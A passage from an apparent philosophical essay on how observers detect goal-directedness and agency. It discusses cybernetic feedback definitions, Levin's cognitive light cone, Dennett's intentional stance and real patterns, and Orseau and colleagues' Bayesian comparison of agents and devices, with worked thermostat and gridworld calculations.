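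Entropy in the demon example is constrained in the same way. Every bit that leaves the gas appears in the memory, so observers who draw different boundaries can convert one another's totals. No one has found a similar conversion rule for agency as a whole. The verdict for one boundary and one test of adaptation cannot be used to calculate the verdict for another pair, so for now the comparison with velocity shows only how agency might work.

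Abel and colleagues may mean only that nothing in the system itself determines the frame. A surveyor's choice of zero point for a map is arbitrary in the same sense, yet distances are still matters of fact. This reading makes their thesis weaker than the word "arbitrary" suggests, but easier to defend. It also fits their request for research into which principles should guide the choice of frame.

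In a footnote to *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that if agency depended on the observer's frame, it would be a property of perspective and not an objective feature of the system. This does not follow, because a train's velocity depends on the frame of reference but is still a fact about how the train moves.

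Kagan and colleagues propose looking inside the system instead. In their scheme, Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but process information in a fixed way, and Class III systems change how they process information as a result of their own activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not sufficient. The scheme is useful because it focuses on mechanisms, which can differ even when behavior is identical.

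Kagan and colleagues' classification still depends on the observer's choices. They list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, but a bang-bang thermostat also just switches the heating fully on or fully off. The second term may refer to a thermostat that turns on at one temperature and off at a higher one, and so has to keep track of its current state. Even then, the boundary between Class II and Class III depends on how the observer describes the system. A thermostat that lowers its target after every warm day changes its own rule if the observer counts the target as part of the rule, but follows a fixed rule if the observer counts the target as part of its memory.

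### Rules for selecting a frame

If frames are necessary but some are better than others, an observer needs a way to choose among them. Samengo proposes weighing the simplicity of a description against the errors it causes. Suppose the demon stops working on weekends and leaves the door open, so that the gas spreads out again. An observer who watches only from Monday to Friday has no reason to abandon the description "the gas wants to shrink". Someone who watches all week finds that this description fails on weekends and can correct it, with little added complexity, by including the day of the week.

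Abel and colleagues also mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible rule, and Dennett's notion of real patterns suggests why such a rule might track something in the world. Its weakness is that how much effort a goal description saves depends on who is predicting. Someone who could follow all 100 molecules and the demon's memory would save little effort by ascribing a wish to the gas.

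Barandiaran and colleagues draw the boundary around processes that sustain one another. For the bean, the boundary includes the roots, stem and leaves, which supply each other, but not the pole, which would stand there without the plant. This rule does not depend on the observer's computing power, but it excludes thermostats and guided missiles, whose goals come from outside. An observer who used it to compare a bean with a missile would therefore be deciding the result in advance.

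Another approach is to reject frames that find agency where there is none. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) tests this in small simulated worlds by measuring, in bits, how much a system's available actions can change later outcomes outside it. A system with only one possible action scores 0. A system driven by an outside schedule, as a lamp is by a timer, scores 1 bit if the observer wrongly models the schedule as the system's own choice, and 0 if the observer models it correctly.

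How far ahead the observer looks also affects the score. One change to Tsiokos's simulated world made no difference to control when measured over one step, but increased it over two or more. Tsiokos denies that this is "an arbitrary observer effect", because the variables and the time horizon help specify the level of description at which an agent exists. The test works well in a simulation, where the programmer knows what is driven from outside. With a plant or a firm, the observer would have to find this out by intervening, for example by stopping a timer to see whether a lamp still switches on.

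### How far an agent's own goals reach

The biologist Michael Levin treats the scale of goals as a fact about the agent. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019), he defines a system's cognitive boundary as the most distant events in space and time that it can measure and tries to regulate. On a diagram with space along one axis and time along the other, this boundary encloses the system's *cognitive light cone*. The name comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains the events that could influence it or be influenced by it.

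A tick has a small cone because it senses only what is next to it and has little memory or foresight. A dog remembers much more but, according to Levin, cannot care about what will happen several miles away or in two weeks. Humans remember about a century at most, plan decades ahead and sometimes try to affect the whole planet. The size of an animal's cone does not depend on how long an observer watches the animal.

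Levin also uses goals to draw the boundary, reversing the order that Abel and colleagues follow. For him, a self consists of the parts that work together toward the same goal states, so cells, organs, animals and swarms can all be selves, one inside another. When experimenters put a tadpole's facial organs in abnormal positions, the organs move along unusual paths and stop once they have formed a largely normal frog face. Levin assigns this goal to the tissue as a whole because the end state is much larger than any cell.

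Levin uses cancer as an example of a shrinking self. Healthy cells help maintain a body for up to about 100 years, while cancer cells may kill it, and themselves, within one. Levin attributes the change to a loss of electrical communication. His later account, *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, describes channels between neighboring cells as a way for a self's borders to expand or contract. In experiments that Levin cites, researchers changed the voltage of one group of cells in genetically normal tadpoles, which made pigment cells elsewhere behave like spreading cancer. This is good evidence that communication between cells affects cancer, but weaker evidence about goals, because a biologist could accept the result and describe it entirely in terms of signals and growth.

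The contrast with observer-based views is also less sharp than it looks in the diagram. Levin calls his approach a kind of intentional stance and says that scientists should judge such descriptions by whether they improve prediction and control. According to Closer to Truth's *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, a summary that Levin verified in July 2026, cognitive agents "must be detected empirically". An observer can therefore be wrong about the size of a cone, but the reason to ascribe one is still that it is useful to observers.

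Critics have mostly disputed the biology. *Some philosophical implications of Michael Levin's new paradigm biology* (2024) reports that the biologist Johannes Jaeger, in a harsh essay, "Why TAME is lame", accuses Levin of exaggerating the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. If Jaeger is right, Levin is wrong about the mechanism by which selves grow and shrink. The definition of the cone could still stand, since it does not involve electricity.

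The definition has its own difficulties. Levin mentions people who worry about the ultimate fate of the Sun and work toward long-distance space travel. Their cones extend billions of years ahead if working toward a distant result counts as trying to regulate it, but perhaps only decades if people must be able to affect the result. Levin also uses ordinary space as an axis for every creature, but if Barandiaran and colleagues are right, a bacterium has no access to distance.

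Experiments could still put limits on a cone. A researcher could place poles at increasing distances from different bean plants and find the distance at which the shoots' paths no longer differ from those of plants without a pole. That distance would be a fact about beans under those conditions, whoever measured it. It would set an upper limit on the reach of this particular goal but wouldn't prove that the bean has the goal, because a shoot might respond to a pole without steering toward it.

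## Testing for correction by feedback: the cybernetic definitions

Under the cybernetic definitions, a process steers toward a result, rather than merely responding, if it corrects for whatever pushes it off course. An observer can test for this by disturbing the process and seeing whether it corrects.

Rosenblueth and colleagues gave the idea its best-known early form. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. Their method ignores an object's internal structure and considers only what goes in and what comes out. Behavior, for them, is any change in an object's relation to its surroundings, and they divide it into narrower classes:

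| Class | What sets it apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The object does not supply the energy | A thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Active, without purpose | There is no particular final condition | A clock |
| Purposeful, without feedback | No signal from the goal changes the movement once it has begun | A snake striking at a frog |
| Feedback without prediction | The object heads for where the goal is now | An amoeba following a source |
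| Feedback with first-order prediction | The object heads for where the goal will be | A cat cutting off a running mouse |
| Feedback with second-order prediction | The object predicts two paths | A person throwing a stone at a moving target |

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow call behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and they admit that this is vague. They defend the concept by pointing to voluntary action. A person who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to their mouth, but not how far to contract each muscle. This is a reasonable point about people, but it helps little with machines. Their account of machines relies mainly on feedback, in which the remaining error, the difference between the present state and the goal, controls what the machine does next.

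The class of the snake's behavior can depend on the observation window. The strike is probably too fast for nerve signals from the eye to change it, so a record of the strike alone contains no correction. A record of the whole hunt might show the snake turning as the frog moves and aiming again after a miss. Similarly, someone throwing a stone can adjust their aim until they release it, but can't correct its flight afterward.

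In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) objected that a perfectly still object would be "behaving" on this definition if the things around it moved. He also complained that the paper he was criticizing describes a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite correlation with something else, but never defines "correlation". He doubted that anyone could pick out a machine's goal without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

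Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that there was little in their paper to which Taylor did not object. They had a good example about human purposes, which Tugby (2024) recounts in *The property of goal-directedness*: a weapon could be organized to kill innocent people even though its designer intended nothing of the kind. The designer's purpose therefore does not settle the machine's goal, which is close to the later slogan that "the purpose of a system is what it does". But an observer cannot tell from the example which of the weapon's many effects is its goal. Taylor's still object is less of a problem for their definitions, because "behavior" is only the widest class and the object would not qualify for the purposeful ones.

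### Matching, plasticity and persistence

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) gave a more exact account of the correlation involved, which he called *directive correlation*. An event at one moment changes both the surroundings and the system's response at a second moment, and the response matches the surroundings. Every matched pair of surroundings and response leads to the goal at a third moment, while mismatched pairs do not.

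Suppose a room loses heat at 1 kilowatt with the window shut and 2 kilowatts with it open. A thermostat keeps the room at 20°C by running the heater at 1 kilowatt when the window is shut and 2 when it is open. Swapping these outputs would make the room overheat with the window shut and cool with it open. An observer who visits only when the window is shut sees the heater running at 1 kilowatt, and would see the same if it were stuck at that output. Directive correlation therefore depends partly on what would happen in other circumstances, and Tugby notes that Sommerhoff defined it in those terms.

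The philosopher Ernest Nagel built his account on two marks of goal-directedness. As Tugby defines them, a system has *plasticity* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It has *persistence* if it stays on course by compensating for a certain range of disturbances that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon shows plasticity when it reaches its prey from any corner of a field, and persistence when it changes direction because the prey has moved.

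*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes Nagel's own example, the way the human body keeps the water content of blood at about 90 percent. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes 2012) reports that Nagel did not count the knee jerk as goal-directed because, although it is regular and useful-looking, it lacks persistence.

A marble in a bowl seems to have both marks, since it reaches the bottom from any point on the side and rolls back if someone nudges it. To exclude it, Nagel borrowed a further requirement from Sommerhoff, *orthogonality*, which Okasha calls "somewhat obscure". Suppes explains that the relevant variables must be independent, meaning that no known law of nature ties them together. The heated room meets this requirement because someone could run the heater at any power whatever the temperature, and it takes a thermostat to make the two match.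 The marble fails it because its position in the bowl determines the force that pulls it back.

This requirement suggests that the line between goal-directed systems and others is objective, but Nagel was less sure. In a 1961 passage quoted by Suppes, Nagel leaves open whether the same system may be classified differently "depending on the perspective from which it is viewed". He observes that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. However, that view changed because people learned more about the mechanism, not because they observed the motion on a different timescale.

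### Targets, basins and recovery

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley qualifies, but only weakly, because a barrier across the slope would stop it. A ball and a robot that lifts it over barriers together form a stronger optimizing system, because they can recover from many more kinds of disturbance.

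Since goal-directedness comes in degrees, this seems a better way to treat the marble than a pass-or-fail requirement. A wiki page, *Defining optimization*, similarly concedes that most definitions would include such simple cases and suggests that they are just uninteresting. Flint measures strength by how large a disturbance a system can absorb and in how many dimensions. But the number of dimensions depends on which variables the observer uses. Someone who describes the marble only by its position will count fewer than someone who also records its velocity, although the marble recovers from the same nudges either way.

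The definition excludes rolling billiard balls, because if someone moves one, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement and nothing restores the old one. It also excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not bring back a molecule that has escaped. A tree qualifies because it can sprout a new trunk after someone cuts it down, even though it can't be divided into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Flint therefore assesses whole systems and thinks the question of which part is "the optimizer" often has no answer.

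One of the examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly replaces it with

*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

until the correction is negligible. If someone overwrites the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.414. Flint gives the basin as every number the computer can represent, but this is too generous. If the new guess is −5, the program ends at −1.414, and if it is 100, the next guess is about −3,900 and the numbers grow without limit. From positive guesses the program reliably reaches the right answer only up to about 15.9. Nor does it correct anything after it has stopped. The example is still a good one, but it shows that an observer has to find the edges of a basin by trying different starts and must do so while the process is running.

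Time also matters to the definition because any system sealed in a chamber eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas, so no system keeps moving toward its target forever. Flint suggests specifying a time *T* and asking whether the system tends toward the target up to *T*. The choice of *T* can change whether a system counts as optimizing. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because it does not return to its old orbit after a push. This is true over a few orbits, but air resistance brings a low satellite down within years from almost any orbit near its own, so over decades wreckage on the ground is a target with a wide basin.

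### The disturbance test

These definitions differ about marbles, but they support much the same experiment:

1. Name a variable that the system may be holding steady or moving toward some value.
2. Disturb that variable, and note when and by how much.
3. Record whether it returns, how far and how quickly.
4. Repeat from different starting points and with different kinds of disturbance.
5. Disable the part that seems to make the correction, and repeat the test.

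An observer can easily choose the wrong variable when two variables change together. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down in the water each day. Light and oxygen both vary with sunlight, so an observer who only records ordinary days cannot tell which one the plankton are tracking. An experimenter can find out by using a lamp to change the light alone. Wright concluded that the plankton keep the light around them fairly constant, and that they benefit by getting a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be something like avoiding predators, but this does not affect the test, which identifies what the plankton respond to, not why the response evolved.

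Some goals have no target value for a variable to settle at. Flint mentions a person trying to make money, for whom a higher bank balance is always better. An observer could record income instead of the balance and see whether it recovers after the person loses a customer.

### A thermostat sampled at three intervals

Whether the record shows a return depends on when the observer takes readings. Suppose a thermostat holds a room at 20°C, and someone opens a window briefly so that the temperature drops by 3 degrees. The heater's extra output is proportional to the shortfall, which makes the recovery smooth. (An ordinary on-off thermostat would add a small zigzag.) After *t* minutes the deviation is

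*d*(*t*) = 3*e*^(−*t*/10)

The 10 in this formula is the *time constant*, or correction time, in minutes. Every 10 minutes, the deviation falls to about 37 percent of what it was. Each reading also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees.

| Sampling interval | Deviation one interval after the disturbance | Recovery by then | What the readings show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.95° | 0.05° | A change one-tenth the size of the noise |
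| 10 minutes | 1.10° | 1.90° | A clear return toward 20° |
| 2 hours | 0.00002° | 3.00° | Two normal readings, if the window opened just after the earlier one |

Even with an accurate thermometer, the observer who takes a reading every 2 hours would report that the temperature never changed and nothing needed correcting. An observer who also has an accurate thermometer, but compares the first two readings taken 10 seconds apart, would report that the room was stuck at 17°.

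We can work out which intervals are suitable. The difference between two readings contains two random errors, so its standard deviation is √2 × 0.5, or about 0.71 degrees. For the recovery to be at least twice that, the readings must be far enough apart that

3(1 − *e*^(−Δ/10)) ≥ 1.41

which gives an interval Δ of at least 6.4 minutes. The interval also has an upper limit if the observer does not know when the next disturbance will come. To be sure of catching every 3-degree drop while the room is still at least 1 degree off, or twice the error in one reading, the observer needs

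3*e*^(−Δ/10) ≥ 1

which gives an interval of at most 11 minutes. The suitable range of about 6 to 11 minutes includes the 10-minute correction time. With an interval of 2 hours, a drop at a random moment has only about a 9 percent chance (11 ÷ 120) of showing up this clearly.

The range depends on the thermometer as well as the room. With a thermometer five times as precise, the same calculation gives about 1 to 27 minutes. An observer can also sample faster than the lower limit if they do not rely on neighboring readings. Sixty readings at 10-second intervals cover 10 minutes, and averaging them reduces the random error to about 0.06 degrees if the errors are independent. The average deviations in the first three 10-minute blocks are 1.90, 0.70 and 0.26 degrees, so the room's return is clear. Fast sampling fails mainly when the observation period is short. After one minute the room has recovered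 by only 0.29 degrees, so the six new readings taken by then provide almost no evidence of a return.

Even 10 minutes is too short to tell whether a thermostat is correcting an error, because a rise from 17° to 18.9° also fits a heater that someone has left on. If the room kept warming at the same rate, it would reach 20.8° after 20 minutes and 22.7° after 30. With the thermostat, it would reach 19.6° and then about 19.9°. The observer has to keep watching for two or three correction times to see the temperature level off.

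The observer also needs a record of the disturbances. A week of readings at 20° might mean that the thermostat corrected for a hundred drafts or that nobody opened a window. The observer should therefore take readings about one correction time apart, or more often if they can be averaged, continue for several correction times, and log every disturbance.

An observer who does not yet know the correction time can take frequent readings over a long window and thin them out later. If the readings are too sparse, the observer cannot recover what happened between them.

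The recovery curve does not show what caused the recovery. The same formula describes coffee cooling to room temperature, and warm walls would reheat the air somewhat even with the heating off. The fifth step of the test addresses this problem, which also arose with the marble. The observer could keep the thermostat's sensor at 20° with a small heating pad and let in the cold air again. If the room recovers just as quickly, the thermostat was not responsible for the first recovery. If it recovers much more slowly, feedback sped up the first recovery, whether or not the thermostat has anything like a belief about the room.

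### Goals that are missing or never reached

Feedback can also make a system miss its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagine a machine that chases a moving light but turns too far each time, swinging wider until it misses the light altogether. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, which helps control movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, their hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The patient is surely trying to drink, but the hand does not return to its course after a disturbance.

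How often the observer takes readings also affects the judgment. Suppose a machine starts 3 units to the right of its target and at every step moves toward it by 2.5 times the error. Its positions relative to the target are 3, −4.5, 6.75, −10.1 and 15.2. An observer who records every step sees that the machine always moves toward the target but overshoots. One who records every second step sees only 3, 6.75 and 15.2, so the machine seems to be moving away from the target. The direction of each correction is therefore worth recording along with the final result.

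Other goals concern absent things. Okasha mentions a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. Tugby discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches at a mousehole when no mouse comes out. No signal from a mouse guides the cat, and its crouching fits several goals equally well.

An obvious repair, that the cat is after a mouse if it would have caught one had one appeared, fails if its owner would have offered it salmon at the same moment. The cat would then have given up the hunt, even though it had been waiting for a mouse. Requiring the cat's state of mind to stay the same excludes this case but not cases of outside interference. For example, a bird of prey might regularly wound its victims without killing them because odd shadows spoil its aim, and so behave as though wounding were its goal. Ruling out all obstacles doesn't help if an obstacle is anything that prevents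 the outcome, because the definition then means only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it.

The repair also lets too many things count as goals. Scheffler pointed out that the cat would have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, though it was not crouching there for cream.

Because of these difficulties, Tugby explores the view that goal-directedness is a real property of some systems that explains their patterns of correction, rather than being those patterns. Okasha concludes that behavior does not determine the goal, and that we should either look for an inner state that represents the goal or suspect that people project goals onto nature. He adds that people often give up a goal after one setback, so even deliberate human action does not always involve persistence.

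These are strong objections to the claim that having a goal is only a matter of correcting errors. They are weaker against the disturbance test, because a test can provide evidence of a goal without defining what a goal is. An experimenter could move the salmon off its route halfway and see whether it finds its way back. If it did, that would show steering even if there were no stream at the end. With the cat, the experimenter could block the mousehole or remove the smell of mice and see whether the cat leaves. Neither result would prove what the animal wants, but each would rule out some possible goals. A negative result is weaker evidence, since the cat may prefer a different food that day.

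### What the correction time settles

The thermostat's correction time does not depend on who measures it. An observer who takes readings 5 minutes apart would find deviations of 3 and 1.82 degrees, apart from noise, and one who waits 10 minutes would find 3 and 1.10. Each can divide the interval by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first deviation to the second, and both get a time constant of 10 minutes. In this respect, correction time is more like a table's length than like velocity. Once the observer has chosen the variable and knows how noisy the readings are, the correction time determines which sampling intervals will work and how long the observation window must be.

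The observer must still choose the longest window, the size of disturbance to try, how complete a return must be to count, and which correction to study. Suppose the person who lives in the room checks the heating bill every month and turns the thermostat down whenever the bill is over budget. This feedback corrects spending over months, while the thermostat's feedback corrects temperature over minutes. An observer who watches for an hour will find only the thermostat's correction, and one who reads only the monthly bills will find only the resident's. Their verdicts differ but don't conflict, because they have tested different variables in systems with different boundaries.

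## Testing by prediction: the intentional stance

An observer can look for a goal in a process without disturbing it. The observer assumes a goal, predicts what the process will do next, and checks whether the assumption improved the prediction.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. An observer who takes the *physical stance* uses the thing's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. An observer who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the outside, regardless of whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but this prediction fails if the clock can't work as designed, for example because someone has filled it with liquid helium. An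 observer who takes the *intentional stance* works out what a rational agent in the thing's position ought to believe and want, and predicts that the thing will act accordingly.

A chess program shows why the intentional stance can be worthwhile. The program may have several dozen legal moves, but Dennett, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996), estimates that someone who assumes it wants to win can almost always rule out all but four or five. The observer doesn't need to know anything about the code or the chip. However, the risk of error is higher. Physical predictions are safe but laborious, design predictions fail when the system is broken, and intentional predictions also fail when the program plays badly.

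The strategy seems to work on everything, but Dennett excludes the lectern at which he was speaking because attributing a desire to it added no predictive power. If the lectern believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to remain there, it should stay put. It does, but the audience already knew that it would. Abel and colleagues' broken thermostat fails the test for the same reason, since anyone who has noticed that its output never changes can predict it without mentioning a goal.

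### What the Martians miss

If a goal counts only when it improves an observer's predictions, a more capable observer may find fewer goals. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. People would then seem to have beliefs and desires only relative to observers as limited as themselves.

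Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the telephone and the vibrations of the vocal cords. But countless other movements, by other people as well, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who do not see this miss a real pattern.

In another example, a Martian and an Earthling compete to predict what will follow a telephone call. Mrs. Gardner's side of the call shows that the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian, who makes the same prediction only after calculating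 every turn of the journey, including a slowdown five miles away that prevents a collision.

The Martians' description is complete and accurate at the finest possible level of detail, but they do not know which details could have been different without changing the outcome. They could find out by repeating the calculation with different finger movements and noticing that the market responds in the same way. The examples therefore show that a coarse pattern is there for any observer who asks about alternatives, however powerful that observer is, but they do not show that physics leaves out a fact.

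The reply also changed Dennett's position, or at least how he stated it. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. Ten years later, he wrote that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but that the facts about how well it works are "perfectly objective."

### Shorter descriptions at the price of error

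Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more exact account of what makes a pattern real. He used a program to print several frames of 900 dots. Each frame started from the same design, ten black dots then ten white, repeated along every row, and the program flipped some of the dots at random. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find that description.

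An observer can describe a noisy frame by stating the rule and then giving the exceptions. The saving depends on how much noise there is and how cleverly the observer encodes it. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 9.8 bits (log₂ 900). An ideal code, which exploits the fact that most dots follow the rule, needs only the entropy of the noise:

| Dots flipped | Exceptions | Bits to list each exception by number | Bits with an ideal code |
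|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,416 | 900 |

The rule itself takes a few more bits. At 25 percent noise, an observer who lists the exceptions one by one would conclude that the bars are not worth including in the description, while one with a better code would save about 170 bits. The pattern is equally real for both observers. At 50 percent noise, the pattern no longer exists and no observer can save bits by describing the bars.

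People often do not need an exact copy of the frame. They may want to know only that it shows bars with 25 percent noise, and accept being wrong about a quarter of the dots. In Dennett's example, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern with many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with few. Brown considers Jones's pattern a mere appearance, but Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with much less calculation. Both patterns are real by Dennett's standard, so there may be no single correct level of detail for describing a process, though some levels balance effort against error better than others.

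Changing the grain can discard information that changing the format preserves. If someone writes each group of four bits as a single symbol, the bars become almost impossible to see, because groups of four do not line up with bars of ten. Another observer could still recover the bars, because the symbols preserve all 900 bits. If someone instead records only the number of black dots in each stretch of twenty along a row, the count is always ten in a frame without noise, and the bars cannot be recovered from that record.

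An observer can also choose how finely to divide time, as the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows. Life is a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three neighbors on is on next, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell is off. An observer can use this rule to predict every later state of the grid exactly. Individual cells never move, but a five-cell shape called a glider regains its form after four ticks, one cell farther along a diagonal. An observer who tracks gliders instead of cells can predict where they will be with much less computation, provided that no other patterns get in the way.

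A large enough arrangement of cells could play chess. Dennett estimates that an observer using only the rule would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks to predict a move. Working out white's best move might be enough to make the same prediction. An observer who recorded every cell for 100 ticks would have a flawless record of less than a thousandth of a move, with nothing in it to suggest chess.

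### Dennett on tempo

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett describes "timescale chauvinism," an early form of the idea that Morewedge and colleagues tested as timescale bias. He asks the reader to imagine filming the quickest-witted person they know at 30,000 frames a second and playing the film at 30. A witty reply that took two seconds would last 33 minutes, and few viewers would notice the wit. Time-lapse films of flowers have the opposite effect, drawing viewers almost irresistibly into the intentional stance.

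Dennett then asks whether this is only a bias or whether minds need a certain speed. Like the aliens in Mancuso's story, Martians who thought thousands or millions of times faster than we do would wrongly think us about as stupid as trees. If so, we cannot conclude that something lacks a mind just because it is slow. Nor does it follow that trees have minds, and Dennett denies that plants do. He says only that we can find useful patterns in what they do by taking the intentional stance.

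In his view, a system's speed matters relative to its surroundings. It has to perceive, decide and act soon enough for its action to be of use. Someone who needs two seconds to dodge a stone that arrives in one gains nothing by dodging. A shoot growing toward a fixed pole can take days. Plants evolve new poisons and the animals that eat them evolve new tolerances in response, and each step can take thousands of years.

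An observer can judge the process better by comparing its response time with how quickly the things it must deal with change than by using human pace as the standard.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGregor and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice of stance into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two hypotheses. A *device* is a rule from inputs to outputs, with no goal mentioned. An *agent* chooses its outputs to serve some goal. Each hypothesis is a *mixture*, a weighted average of the predictions of many possible devices or many possible agents. If *D* is the probability that the device mixture gives to the observed behavior, and *A* is the probability that the agent mixture gives to it, Bayes' rule with equal prior odds yields

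*P*(agent | behavior) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

They tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The devices respond only to the triangle's last move and what lies directly ahead, which allows 4²⁴ fixed rules, or about 280 trillion. Each agent's goal is one of the four balloons. The agent usually takes a best step toward its balloon but makes a different move at some error rate, and the mixture averages over all possible error rates.

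The results are *negative log likelihoods*, −ln *D* and −ln *A*, so a lower value means a better prediction. They are measured in *nats*, and the result of a fair coin toss is worth about 0.69 nats. Each nat by which one hypothesis scores lower than the other multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.7.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device by 19.5 |
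| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device by 25.5 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent by 6.9 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent by 11.5 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device by 2.5 |

The straight run favors an agent by about 940 to 1. The detour favors one even more strongly, so inefficient movement can still be evidence of an agent. The triangle wasted 30 steps, but the balloon was hard to reach, and a rule that responds only to the next cell would be unlikely to get the triangle there.

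The random run gives a 92 percent probability of a device, but this result means little. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability gives a log loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, per step, which is 138.6 nats over 100 steps, and both hypotheses did worse than that. The calculation divides all the probability between devices and agents, so one of them has to be rated more probable even when neither predicts well. An observer should therefore also compare each hypothesis with chance. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a score for how well a goal hypothesis predicts, includes this comparison.

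### A run with two goals

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. Orseau and colleagues scored the same moves with two kinds of agent:

| Hypothesis | Negative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Device | 64.49 |
| Agent with a single goal | 92.14 |
| Agent that can switch goals | 30.30 |

If agents may have only one goal, the evidence favors the device by nearly 28 nats, or odds of about a trillion to one. If they may switch goals, it favors the agent by 34 nats, or about 700 trillion to one. The triangle's path and the observation window are the same in both comparisons. The single-goal agent model predicts the path poorly because many of the moves lead away from whichever balloon the observer chooses as the goal.

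A window that covers two goals can therefore make an agent look like a device. An observer could avoid this by cutting the record where the triangle turns and scoring each part separately. The single-goal model would probably score best on both parts. But choosing the best cut after seeing the path can make many aimless paths look purposeful, so the score should include a penalty for that choice.

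The switching model has such a penalty. It gives a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) to a change of goal at step *t*, so the penalty for a change is about ln(*t* + 1) nats, plus ln 4 for specifying which of the four goals comes next. At step 50 that is 5.3 nats. Allowing a switch improved the agent's score by 61.8 nats, far more than the penalty for a single change. For an agent that changed its goal at every step, the penalty would be more than ln 4 each time, which is worse than guessing the moves at random. Allowing switches can therefore help predict an agent that changes its goal occasionally, but not one that supposedly does so all the time.

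Short windows, by contrast, leave the goal uncertain. Early in the run, several balloons lay in roughly the same direction, so the model could not identify the target. After the turn, it identified the green balloon with certainty only once the triangle had passed the entrance to a corridor. An observer who stopped watching before then could have good evidence that the triangle was an agent without knowing its goal.

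An observer who watches for longer may also need to attribute a larger goal instead of a switch between goals. A courier who visits ten addresses in a day has ten goals if each address counts as one, but only one if the goal is to deliver every parcel. Orseau and colleagues included only single balloons in their list of possible goals, so they could not use their model to choose between these two descriptions.

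### What the observer knows and can compute

The results depend on the choice of equal prior odds. An observer who believed beforehand that only one moving triangle in a thousand was an agent would be almost undecided about the straight run, with a probability of about 49 percent. The results depend even more on which devices and agents are listed as possible. "Avoid walls" was not one of the four goals, so the wall-following run was never tested against the goal that fits it best.

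A small example shows how much the list of devices can matter. Suppose four long corridors meet at a center, with a balloon at the end of each. A triangle starts at the center, already facing right, and moves right at every step. For *n* steps, Orseau and colleagues' formulas for agents with a single goal give

*D* = 6 / [(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)]

*A* = (1 + 3 × 3^(−*n*)) / [4(*n* + 1)]

| Steps watched | Device, *D* | Agent, *A* | Odds of an agent |
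|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.0035 | 0.0227 | 6.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.0119 | 21 to 1 |

The triangle looks more like an agent the longer the observer watches, but a ball rolling down the corridor would produce the same record and the same odds. The device mixture predicts this record poorly because it gives the simple rule "keep going" no more weight than each of the many erratic ones. An observer who knows about rolling balls might give that rule half of the device mixture's weight. *D* then stays above 0.5, and after 20 steps the odds are about 42 to 1 in favor of a device.

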